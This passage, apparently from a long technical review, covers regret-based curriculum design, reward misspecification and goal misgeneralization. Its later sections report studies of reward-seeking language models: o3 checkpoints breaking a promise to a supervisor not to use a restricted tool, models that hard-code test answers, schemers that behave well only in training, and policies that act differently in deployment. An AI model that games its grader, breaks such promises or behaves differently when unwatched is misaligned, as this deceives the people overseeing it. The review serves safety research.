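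Differences between the ten heads' predictions could give some warning. If some heads had learned to predict reward at the coin and others at the wall, their predictions would match on all the usual levels but differ on the level with the misplaced coin. Averaging the predictions hides the difference. With six heads for the wall and four for the coin, the agent would receive a reward of 0.6 at the wall and 0.4 at the coin, and training would favor going to the wall. The heads also share most of one network and learn from the same recordings, so all ten may make the same mistake.

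Defining the reward separately from the recordings avoids this problem. In Rigter and colleagues' approach, developers supply the reward function after the world model is finished. The function still has to be correct in predicted situations, which may differ from anything its developers had in mind.

### Chasing the model's mistakes

Hand-built simulators have faults that agents can exploit, and world models probably have more, since their predictions are least reliable where recordings are scarce. The second error term in Rigter and colleagues' bound describes this danger, because it is the model's error under the policy that looks best in the model. A policy can look best because the model predicts better outcomes than the policy would actually produce.

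A small amount of exploitation is enough to make the guarantee useless. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound multiplies the sum of the two errors by 19,800. If the model's average error is 0.0001 along each policy, the bound on regret is about 4. If the policy that looks best in the model then spends 1% of its time in a region where the prediction is wrong half the time, its average error rises by about 0.005, which adds 99 to the bound.

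A designer that seeks high regret could steer the agent toward such regions. If the world model sometimes makes cheese appear where there was none, an agent that reaches it gets more reward than its critic predicted, and the designer saves the start state for replay.

IMAC's score may be especially sensitive to flickering objects. Suppose cheese appears in the distance and the critic's prediction rises by 0.5, then the cheese disappears three steps later and the prediction falls by 0.5. Positive value loss adds the two errors, which almost cancel, while IMAC's score discards the negative error and counts the whole rise. The designer would then favor start states with flickering objects, even though the flicker did not change the return.

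Other features of IMAC limit the damage. Rollouts are short and begin in real recorded states, so the agent has little time to move far from the data. Güzel and colleagues vary the length partly to keep the agent from exploiting a fixed end step. The agents also scored well on the real games, which shows that exploitation did not ruin their skill. Longer rollouts in more open worlds would give the agent more opportunity to exploit the model, and the curriculum shifted toward longer rollouts late in training.

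Drift also makes regret estimates unreliable. MaxMC uses the agent's highest recorded return in a level, on the assumption that the level stays the same between rollouts. If the cheese drifted toward the mouse during one rollout, the agent could not match that return in the others. The level's estimated regret would then stay high, and no policy could reduce it.

### Asking for unusual worlds

Large world models have a clear advantage over IMAC and hand-built simulators because a developer may only need to describe a level in words, rather than program a parameter for the coin's position or find a recording with the coin in the wrong place. A language model could write thousands of these descriptions. Training on varied data from many sources could also let the world model combine things that rarely occur together, such as a familiar warehouse with its shelves in unfamiliar places.

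A person or algorithm still has to find the right request. A designer could search for it by making changes to a request and keeping those where the agent's regret is high, as ACCEL does with edits to a maze. But this search requires a reward, which Genie 3 does not supply, and replay requires a world that stays the same between attempts.

The world model may also reverse what the prompt specified. Google's published prompt for one Genie 4 demonstration asked for a motorcyclist without a helmet, but Popular AI cites viewers who noticed that the rider acquired one partway through. This is an informal observation of a single clip, and the cause is unknown. If the model was drifting toward what is common in its training data, that tendency would be especially harmful for distinguishing levels, which are unusual by design. A world model that slowly moved the cheese back to the corner would turn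 such a level into an ordinary one.

Testing an agent in generated worlds is much less demanding than training it in them. A person could request a world with the coin in an odd place, run the agent for a minute and see where it goes. This requires no regret estimate, replay or learned reward, and the world may only need to stay consistent for that minute. If the agent competently navigated the level but ran past the coin, that would be good evidence that it had learned a proxy goal. Reaching the coin would be weaker evidence that it had learned the intended goal, because the tests would cover only the situations that someone thought to request.

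### Whether to avoid uncertain levels or study them

An obvious precaution against model errors is to estimate the model's uncertainty, for instance from disagreement between several predictors, and to subtract it from the level's score:

score = estimated regret − weight × uncertainty

The difficulty is that distinguishing levels are rare in the recordings, so the model is likely to be uncertain about them too. Take three candidates for a mouse that always runs to the corner:

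| Level | Estimated regret | Uncertainty | Score with a weight of 0.5 | Score with a weight of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary maze that the mouse sometimes fails | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Cheese really in an unusual place | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Cheese that exists only through a model error | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

With these invented numbers, any weight either admits both of the last two rows or excludes both. A cautious designer would exclude both and train the mouse on ordinary mazes, where running to the corner works. *Imagined Autocurricula* avoids this choice by averaging the heads' predictions, but Güzel and colleagues list better uncertainty estimates as future work.

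WAKER treats uncertainty as a reason to collect data, which suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. Developers could recreate the uncertain level in the real environment and record what happens. If the cheese is really there, the model's predictions improve and the level becomes safe to train on. If it isn't, the model learns from the new recordings that cheese does not appear from nowhere, and the false regret disappears. The same approach could work for rewards. Where the reward heads disagree about whether the coin or the wall gives the reward, a person could label the outcome.

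Neither study tests this combination. It would also require some of the real-world work that world models are meant to avoid. WAKER can choose its next environment by setting parameters, but the owner of a warehouse robot would have to move real shelves. The method would also miss levels on which all the predictors are confidently wrong, which might happen if the coin was beside the wall in every recording they were trained on.

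## The reward signal, and goals that no training level can tell apart

A level designer calculates regret from the reward that developers supply, so an error in the reward also affects which levels it chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, but hand-written rewards are most likely to be wrong in rare levels, and a regret-maximizing designer tends to select levels where the reward is wrong. Even with a correct reward, an agent that pursues reward itself, instead of the goal behind it, can have zero regret in every training level. There is some theoretical reason to think that varied training favors such agents, but little direct evidence.

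### Why hand-written rewards fail in rare levels

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates reward misspecification with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn into gold. The wish matched what Midas wanted for stones and furniture, but not for food, water and his daughter.

The errors that remain in a reward function tend to affect only rare levels, because developers fix the errors they notice. An error that affects one level in three soon produces strange behavior, but one that affects one level in 10,000 may never come up in testing.

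In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a method called inverse reward design on this observation. They treat a written reward as evidence of what developers want in the situations the developers had in mind, not as a definition of what they want everywhere. In their main example, developers choose rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava, which the developers had not considered.

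Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes the same assumption about rare cases. The assumption is safer there if a person has labeled each rare example, whereas a reward function has to score situations that nobody has looked at.

### How maximizing regret amplifies a fault

Suppose the mouse's developers write a program that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when the mouse touches something yellow. In 999 levels out of 1,000, the cheese is the only yellow object. The remaining level also contains a bar of yellow soap. The soap is two steps from the mouse and the cheese is five steps away, so with γ = 0.9 the two possible policies compare as follows:

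| Policy in the soap level | Return under the written reward | Regret that the designer calculates | Return under the true goal | True regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the cheese | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Go to the soap | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Under domain randomization, learning to prefer soap could raise a cheese-seeking mouse's average return by only 0.00024. Training might well stop before so small a gain changed the mouse's goal, leaving it with the right goal despite the faulty reward.

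A regret-maximizing designer removes this protection. Once the mouse's regret in ordinary mazes has fallen to, say, 0.02, the soap level has the highest regret. If the designer makes such levels half of training, the incentive to prefer soap rises 500-fold, to 0.12. The same mechanism that corrects a corner-seeking mouse then works against the true goal.

A fault is worse if it lets the mouse collect the reward repeatedly. If touching the soap does not end the episode, a mouse that sits on it earns 1 at every step, for a total return of about 9. The cheese-seeking mouse then has a regret of more than 8, whereas moving the cheese out of the corner can't produce a regret above 1. One such fault would crowd out the levels that expose a proxy goal.

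Better regret estimates make the problem appear sooner. An exact solver that used the written reward would find the soap immediately, while an estimator based on the mouse's best return so far would miss it until the mouse touched the soap by accident. Once the mouse has learned to go to the soap, the calculated regret falls to 0 and the designer moves on to other levels, so a chart of regret over time looks the same as it would after a successful correction.

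### Treating the written reward as evidence

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified in rare levels that distinguish between goals, and still encourage safe behavior there. Inverse reward design is one way to do this. It infers which true goals would have made the written reward a sensible choice for the levels the developers had in mind. "Reach the cheese" and "reach anything yellow" lead to the same behavior in every maze without soap, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both.

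Suppose the mouse treats the two goals as equally likely. In the soap level, going to the cheese earns 0.66 under either goal. Going to the soap earns 0.90 under one and 0 under the other, an average of 0.45. The cheese is therefore the better choice on average. It is also better in the worst case, the standard Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to plan their robot's route.

Minimax regret is less reassuring. If a designer could choose the goal as well as the level, and the mouse could not see which goal applied, some regret would be irreducible, as with the two closed boxes. The mouse would minimize its worst-case regret by going to the soap in about 27% of episodes. Adding candidate goals to the level space is therefore not enough. The agent also needs a more cautious rule for choosing between them.

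Caution also has a drawback. If the developers only pictured mazes with the cheese in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are also equally good explanations of their reward. A mouse that doubted the reward in every unusual maze would doubt it in the mazes that are supposed to correct its goal. To remove a proxy goal, the designer has to trust the reward in rare levels, but doing so can amplify a fault in the reward. The designer cannot tell from the written reward alone whether to trust it in a given level.

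### Asking people about a few levels

Before the agent trains on the levels with the highest regret, developers could watch two episodes from each, the agent's own and the one with the highest known return. They could often tell quickly which is really better. If it is the highest-return episode, the level is a useful correction, but if it is the agent's own, the reward is faulty. In the soap level, they would see one mouse reach the cheese and another touch a bar of soap.

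Regret lets this kind of review take little work. Someone checking random mazes would need to look at about 1,000 to find one with soap, while a designer with good regret estimates would put one at the top of the list. One correction to the reward would also fix every other level with soap.

The timing matters because a fault that the agent has already learned to exploit no longer produces regret. The reviewers must also be able to tell which episode is better. That is easy in a maze but hard if the agent has written a long computer program, because the worse result may look better.

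People can also help after deployment. For cases where every level available beforehand is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Such an agent doesn't need a distinguishing level in training, but it must notice when a situation is unfamiliar.

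### Why some wrong goals produce no regret

Human review can correct the reward, but some wrong goals persist even when the reward is correct. The main example is reward-seeking in large language models, which developers increasingly train by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. A grader, usually an automated process, scores each attempt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking in this sense, as the cheese-seeking mouse does, because it doesn't represent a grader.

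The argument that level design cannot remove reward-seeking has five steps:

1. Regret depends only on returns. Two policies that earn the same return in a level have the same regret there, whatever produces their behavior.
2. A capable reward-seeker works out what the grader rewards in each level and does it, so it earns the best possible return everywhere.
3. It therefore has no regret in any level, and the designer has no reason to select levels that would change it.
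4. Every training level has a grader, because without a reward there is no regret to calculate.
5. In deployment, the grader may be missing, or it may have no further influence on the agent. Training has not determined what a reward-seeker does then.

The first and fourth steps follow from how the method works. The second is an idealization. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical analysis from March 2026, lists three conditions for it: the model must be intelligent enough, it must be possible to infer what earns reward, and there must be no penalty for long reasoning. Højmark and colleagues note that current models make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards. These mistakes produce regret, but training on them mostly makes the model better at predicting the grader.

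The fifth step could turn out well or badly. Without a grader, a reward-seeker might behave very badly, or it might act as a good grader would reward and so behave well, as noted in the discussion below *Physics of RL*. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind has no reason to satisfy graders that can no longer affect that objective.

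If the reward is also faulty, the designer pushes the mouse toward reward-seeking. In the soap level, a reward-seeking mouse would go to the soap and have a calculated regret of zero, while a mouse with the true goal would have a regret of 0.24 and be trained further until it changed.

### Policies that tell training from deployment

An agent does not need any concept of reward to behave differently in deployment. Suppose every training maze has a lit lamp in one wall, and the mouse goes to the cheese if the lamp is on and to the corner if it is off. This mouse has no regret in any training level. Theorem 2's guarantee does not cover mazes where the lamp is off, because they are outside the level space.

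Developers who thought of the lamp could add it to the simulator's parameters. An unlit maze that still gave a reward for the cheese would then be an ordinary distinguishing level, and the designer would find it. Levels that closely imitate deployment can therefore expose some of these policies, but not those that rely on a difference the simulator cannot reproduce.

Designed levels are also less effective against a reward-seeker, which may learn from an unlit maze only that unlit mazes are graded too. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this concern from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

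Policies with a separate plan for deployment may be less common than plain reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers, which behave well in training only to serve a long-term goal, with fitness-seekers, which pursue whatever training selects for. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether behaving well still serves its goal. If the answer is always yes in training, the reasoning for handling a no is never used and may degrade. The same could happen to the mouse's rule for unlit mazes. This is only a tendency, so such a policy could still survive.

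### Changing the agent's beliefs instead of its levels

If no level can separate a reward-seeker from an agent with the true goal, developers need another kind of test. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, change what the model believes about its grader and observe whether its behavior follows:

1. They write two sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
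2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it

with the other authority always on the opposite side. Forcing this choice matters because a model that only learned that its grader liked a behavior might infer that users liked it too.

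The team applied the test to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish without the tool. It broke its promise at these rates, each measured over about 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
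| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested neutral choices of programming style, such as which kind of loop to write. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The model had become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

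The team tested the method on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for higher reward. This version's average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had a weaker tendency to cheat.

Reading the model's reasoning would have missed some of this behavior. On evaluations that target reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

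The rise during training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so the result limits how far the o3 finding extends but does not refute it.

### Whether variety makes reward-seeking more likely

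Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training because it works in many environments. But their checkpoints differ in how much training they had, and the study did not separately vary how diverse the training was.

*Physics of RL* addresses diversity directly with a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and the expected reward in an environment is

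*p* × reward-seeking skill + (1 − *p*) × local skill

where *p* is the probability of reasoning about reward, and each skill is the average reward earned in that way. Training raises *p* where reward-seeking skill is higher. It also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it, up to the same ceiling. Reward-seeking therefore has to spread before local skill catches up.

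Diversity affects this race through transfer, which is how much learning in one environment carries over to others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, local skill catches up after 100 batches of practice in an environment and does not transfer, while reward-seeking needs 1,000 batches to take over but transfers completely. With one environment, local skill wins easily. If the same total amount of training is split across 20 environments, local skill needs 2,000 batches to catch up in all of them, and reward-seeking wins because it still needs only 1,000.

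The critical diversity is the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to dominate. It is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another showed the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking was an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

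These results follow from the assumptions, not from observations of real training. *Physics of RL* calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into two types and that local skill never carries over to reward-seeking skill. It proposes testing the model on small language models that start with an artificially raised tendency to reason about reward. If the hypothesis is right, training on more environments should let reward-seeking take over even when that tendency starts weaker.

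There is some evidence that this kind of mathematics can describe real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation borrowed from population genetics to predict how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning:

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη × *g* × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, *L* is the logarithm of its odds, *g* is its reward advantage in standard deviations, and κη is a learning constant. Predictions from a behavior's starting share and advantage together were more accurate than those from starting share alone. The equation also shows why rare behaviors spread slowly. With a constant advantage, a behavior that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes nearly ten times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 1%. If many environments reinforce the same behavior, it can get through this slow phase sooner.

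Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, presents a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

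Good behavior can generalize in the same way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a broader training run. The model improved on dozens of evaluations, including some with domains, tasks and grading setups not used in the training, even when the beneficial-trait data came from a single domain. Learning to please one particular grader would not explain this well, but a model that seeks reward more generally might still score highly, because evaluations have graders too.

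### What carries over to level design

None of these studies used a level designer, so any conclusion about UED is an inference. The argument about regret applies most directly to UED, because it holds for any method that evaluates an agent by its reward. A designer cannot distinguish between goals that produce no regret in any level. For a sufficiently capable model, these include both the true goal and reward-seeking.

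The toy model's prediction about variety applies less clearly to the cheese mazes. In the toy model, everything except reward-seeking is a local skill that may transfer poorly. In the mazes, the true goal is the same in every level, so "go to the cheese" should transfer as well as any other strategy, and more variety gives reward-seeking no obvious advantage. For a language model trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, however, "do what the grader rewards" may be one of the few strategies that fit them all. "Do what the user intends" may be another, and the toy model does not compare the two.

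A designer could also reduce variety as well as add it. ACCEL, for example, may train an agent on many edited copies of a few mazes, which could reduce the number of distinct environments it practices in. But a designer that keeps choosing levels where local skills fail would delay the point at which those skills catch up with reward-seeking. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Small agents are probably not at risk. The mouse's input contains nothing about how training works, so it has no grader to represent. The concern begins with models that know they are in training and can reason about how someone will score them. The belief-based test can examine these models, and developers could run it on checkpoints throughout a UED run.

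For such models, errors in the reward may do harm in two ways. A designer that amplifies faulty levels gives the model repeated practice at earning reward by doing the wrong thing. Redwood Research deliberately gave much the same kind of training to the version of gpt-oss-120b with the 86-point grader gap. Checking the levels with the highest regret before training on them would therefore protect the behavior in those levels and also remove some of the practice that may teach a model to put its grader first.

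## Whether regret-based design scales to open-ended environments

The direct evidence that regret-based design can correct an agent's goal comes from small mazes, each built around one known proxy. In an open-ended environment, agents keep encountering situations that nobody listed in advance. Automatic curricula have trained skilled agents in very large simulated worlds, but most of those agents received their goals as part of their input, and the experiments measured their performance. There is not yet direct evidence that the method would also correct goals at that scale.

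### Why more capable systems could help

A level designer can be an AI system, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect designers to improve along with the agents they train. A more capable designer should be better at finding or building the rare levels where an agent has high regret. That would be valuable in a safety technique, because a wrong goal is otherwise more dangerous in a more capable agent.

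The argument works only if designers get better at finding agents' mistakes at least as fast as those mistakes get harder to find. It is also weaker if the same model designs the levels and acts in them, a possibility that Jiang raises for language models. A designer that associates cheese with corners as strongly as the mouse does may never propose a maze with the cheese away from a corner.

Jiang makes a different argument for scaling. An agent stops learning once it has mastered a fixed set of simulated environments, while the real world keeps producing new challenges. Randomly sampling from a larger level space does not solve this, because useful levels can become a smaller share of the space as it grows. A designer that tracks the agent's weaknesses could keep finding useful levels as long as the space contains any.

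Jiang concedes that none of the environments in the thesis would sustain open-ended learning, since an agent would eventually master all their obstacles. Open-ended design would need a generator that can express any task. Large generative models are the leading candidate, although they too learn from a finite dataset.

### DeepMind's XLand agents

DeepMind ran the largest early experiments. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulator that generates 3D worlds and games for up to three players. In each game, every player has a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and earns a reward of 1 at every step on which that goal holds. DeepMind (2021) reported roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps,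 1,000 times as many as in most of the cheese-maze runs.

The algorithm chose training tasks based on the agent's results. Before accepting a task, it ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that did not seriously attempt the task. It accepted the task if the agent did not succeed too easily and clearly beat the control, and the control did poorly. Stooke and colleagues found this filter particularly important compared with uniform sampling. The final agent earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

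The filter does not use regret, and it could make a misgeneralized goal harder to correct. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, and so does a mouse that never moves. The filter would reject that maze because the agent does no better than the control, even though the maze exposes the agent's proxy goal.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor, AdA, that trained in an extended XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Some tasks had hidden rules, such as one that replaced two objects with a third when the two came close together. AdA had up to six attempts at each training task and kept its memory between them, so it could experiment in early attempts and use what it learned in later ones.

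The team chose AdA's tasks using either an extended version of the earlier filter or robust level replay, with regret approximated from errors in the agent's predictions. The replay score used only the last attempt at each task because the team wanted tasks at the limit of what AdA could do after adapting. Both methods strongly improved performance and sample efficiency over uniform sampling. AdA adapted to unfamiliar hand-written tasks about as quickly as people did.

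Regret-based selection can therefore improve skill in a vast task space, but the evidence about goals is less direct. Both agents received an encoding of the goal as input, and the same world could come with many goals, so an agent that always pursued one of them would have lost reward in most tasks. That variety probably protects well against simple proxies such as "go to the corner". But the 2021 agent also had habits that did not depend on its goal, such as seeking out another player to see what it was doing. This could be sensible information-gathering or a habit that merely paid off on average, and a high average score is consistent with either explanation.

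### When a language model writes the levels

XLand's developers had to program every kind of object and relation that a task could contain. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, a method in which a language model writes levels for the survival game Craftax as Python programs:

1. The algorithm picks an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose variants have all been too hard so far. It favors levels with high learnability.
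2. The language model receives a description of this level and the agent's success rates, and it describes a new level.
3. It turns the description into code that sets the terrain, creatures, starting equipment, some of the rules and a goal.
4. If the code runs, the agent trains on the new level, along with older levels and the ordinary game.

The other level designers in the comparison could choose only the random seed, which changes the terrain but not the rules. After 2 billion training steps, the agents had these average returns in new worlds of the ordinary game:

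| Training method | Average return |
| --- | --- |
| DiCode with a model of 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |
| The same, but with earlier levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| DiCode with a model of 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| DiCode with a model of 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| The 235-billion model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.82 |
| Best method without a language model | 41.59 |
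| The 235-billion model knows nothing about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

Larger language models wrote more useful levels, which supports Abdel Sadek and colleagues' expectation with regard to skill. But the largest model was no help without information about the agent. With that information, agents trained on its levels defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of episodes. These rates fell to 0.6% and 0.1% when the algorithm picked earlier levels at random, and were 0% for the methods without a language model.

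Craftax gives frequent small rewards for actions such as eating and collecting materials. Without an extra incentive, agents collected these rewards and ignored the level's goal, so the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent was not trying to complete. The researchers solved this by telling the agent each level's goal and adding a bonus for completing it, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

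The agents were pursuing what they were rewarded for, so this was not goal misgeneralization. But it does show that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that is unable to do the task from one that is pursuing a different goal. If a corner-seeking mouse failed a maze, a language model given that result might treat the maze as too hard and generate an easier one, perhaps with the cheese nearer the corner.

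DiCode trains the agent on every new level that runs, whatever its score. This could help with proxy goals, because the agent would get at least some training on a level that exposes one. But if the agent never succeeded there, the level's learnability would be 0 and the algorithm would seldom replay it.

### Designing the task along with the level

Conventional designers, like language models, can invent goals and levels together. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) extended level replay and ACCEL to pairs of a Minigrid level and a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The agent received the task as a diagram of its stages and earned a reward only for completing the last stage.

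When the researchers sampled tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Many tasks mentioned objects the level did not contain. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while the regret-based designers filled their buffers with solvable pairs and trained much better agents. The researchers then restricted each task to objects in its level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. With this change, random sampling produced agents as good as those trained by the regret-based designers, with a success rate of about 92% on the hand-designed tests. In this setting, most of the benefit of regret came from filtering out impossible problems.

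Joint design may have an advantage for goals that these tests did not measure. If a mouse must sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the dish in the same maze, it loses reward by always going to the dish. Changing the instruction can therefore expose a proxy without moving any object. This works only for goals that the instructions can express, and only if the level does not determine the instruction. One version of ACCEL in the study began with rooms that held a single object, where an agent could ignore which object its task named. An agent that did this would lose reward once later edits added objects.

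### Choosing tasks for language-model training

Jiang suggested in 2023 that methods like level replay could improve language models trained by reinforcement learning. A level would then be a task and the grader that scores the answer. If a task has a known correct answer, the best possible score is also known, so regret is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's success rate.

Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), suits a common way of training these models, in which the algorithm samples several answers to a task and favors those that score above the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, none scores above the average. With eight answers, the chance of at least one pass and one failure is over 99% when *p* is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 and 8% when it is 0.01. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* ranks its tasks on the same principle.

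Such scores measure how much a model can still learn about satisfying the grader. Suppose a coding model passes every test by hard-coding the expected answers. Its success rate is 1, so its regret and learnability are both 0, and the designer drops the task. If the model cheats this way in half its attempts and fails the others, learnability is at its maximum, and further training teaches it to cheat more often. Only a changed task, such as one with different hidden tests, would penalize the shortcut.

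A designer can also look for bad behavior directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to collect varied prompts that elicit unsafe answers from a language model. Developers have used it to test and improve models including Meta's Llama 3 models. Rainbow Teaming comes much closer to testing intended behavior than a success rate on programming tasks does. But it depends on a judge that recognizes bad answers, and it targets a model's responses to hostile prompts instead of the goal the model pursues in ordinary work.

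### Finding one level among too many

The most basic objection to scaling is that no designer can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible levels. A 13-by-13 maze has 169 squares, each either wall or floor, which gives 2¹⁶⁹, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰, wall layouts, without counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese.

The number of levels matters less than how common the useful ones are. In the cheese mazes, moving the cheese to almost any other square exposes the corner-seeking mouse, whatever the walls look like. The number of random draws that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one useful level is about 3 divided by their frequency:

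| Frequency of useful levels | Random draws needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A run of 200 million steps in the cheese mazes covered about 1.6 million random mazes, so a one-in-a-million level had an 80% chance of appearing at least once.

Editing levels can be far more efficient than sampling them at random. Suppose a useful level needs three unusual features, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. Random sampling takes a million draws on average to produce all three together. A designer that adds one feature at a time and keeps each success needs about 300 attempts. But this works only if each feature raises the score by itself. If the mouse ignores the cheese only when all three features are present, a maze with two of them has zero regret, so its score gives no basis for keeping it.

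Language models offer another way to scale level design, because they do not have to search blindly. A model trained on text about mazes can suggest moving the cheese without first trying many wall layouts. But its suggestions will favor mistakes that people have written about, and a trained network may make mistakes that nobody has described.

### Scoring without knowing the best result

A designer also needs to identify which levels are useful. In an open-ended task such as running a household, nobody knows the best possible return, so nobody can calculate regret exactly.

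A rough comparison is enough to expose many wrong goals. If some other policy earns 0.7 in a level and the agent earns 0.2, the agent's regret is at least 0.5, whatever the best possible return is. Samvelyan's thesis uses this kind of comparison to find weaknesses in TiZero, a strong football-playing policy. The method, MADRID, varies the positions on the field and keeps situations where TiZero does worst relative to several reference policies. It divides the field into 160 cells by ball position and searches each for high-regret situations, so it doesn't return many versions of the same mistake.

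Comparing the agent with reference policies can prove that its regret is high, but not that it is low, because the reference policies may share the agent's proxy goal. Theorem 2 requires that no policy could do much better than the agent on any level, which is much harder to establish.

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, an open-ended level space would pose a problem, because it always contains solvable tasks that the agent has not yet learned. Jiang's thesis gives an example using POET, an older method that evolves difficult terrains together with a specialist walking agent for each. On six of POET's hardest terrains, agents trained with ACCEL to handle terrain in general succeeded in 0% to 12% of trials on average. If a specialist can cross such a terrain, the general agent's regret there is still close to its maximum.

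One such level can undo the guarantee for all the others, as the two closed boxes did for the mouse. A designer that chose levels purely by regret might spend all its time on the terrain. Jiang points out that regret-based curricula assume the agent can learn to solve any high-regret task they propose, an assumption that often fails when success requires extensive exploration.

A practical response is to divide the level space into regions and search for high-regret levels within each, as MADRID does with the football field. Jiang recommends a similar division to keep ACCEL from concentrating on one part of a large space. A maze with misplaced cheese would then compete for training time with other mazes instead of with the hardest terrain. Dividing the space could preserve the practical benefit of regret, but no single guarantee would cover the whole space.

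### Levels that contain other agents

Real environments also contain people and other AI systems, which adapt to what the agent does. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended regret-based design to competitive two-player games. Its designer chooses a level and an opponent together. The opponents are earlier copies of the agent, saved during training, and each has its own buffer of levels where the agent's regret against that opponent is high.

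Choosing a level and an opponent separately can miss the worst combination. In the team's illustration, pairing the level that has the highest average regret with the opponent that has the highest average regret gives the agent a regret of 0.4. Another pair gives a regret of 0.6, although neither its level nor its opponent has the highest average.

In a laser-tag game and a racing game, MAESTRO's agents outperformed agents trained with six combinations of existing methods for choosing levels and opponents. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium and both players see everything, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy in every level the designer uses.

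These results and guarantees cover games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Cooperation is harder in one respect, because agents that train together often develop arbitrary signals that, as Jiang notes, neither people nor separately trained agents can interpret. Low regret with familiar partners is therefore poor evidence that an agent will cooperate well with new ones.

The choice of partners also limits which proxy goals a designer can expose. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent had learned to follow its expert partner, and this became clear only when it was paired with a partner that took a wrong route. Even if MAESTRO handled cooperative games, it would have supplied such a partner only if an earlier copy of the agent happened to take a wrong route.

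### The cost of building large enough worlds

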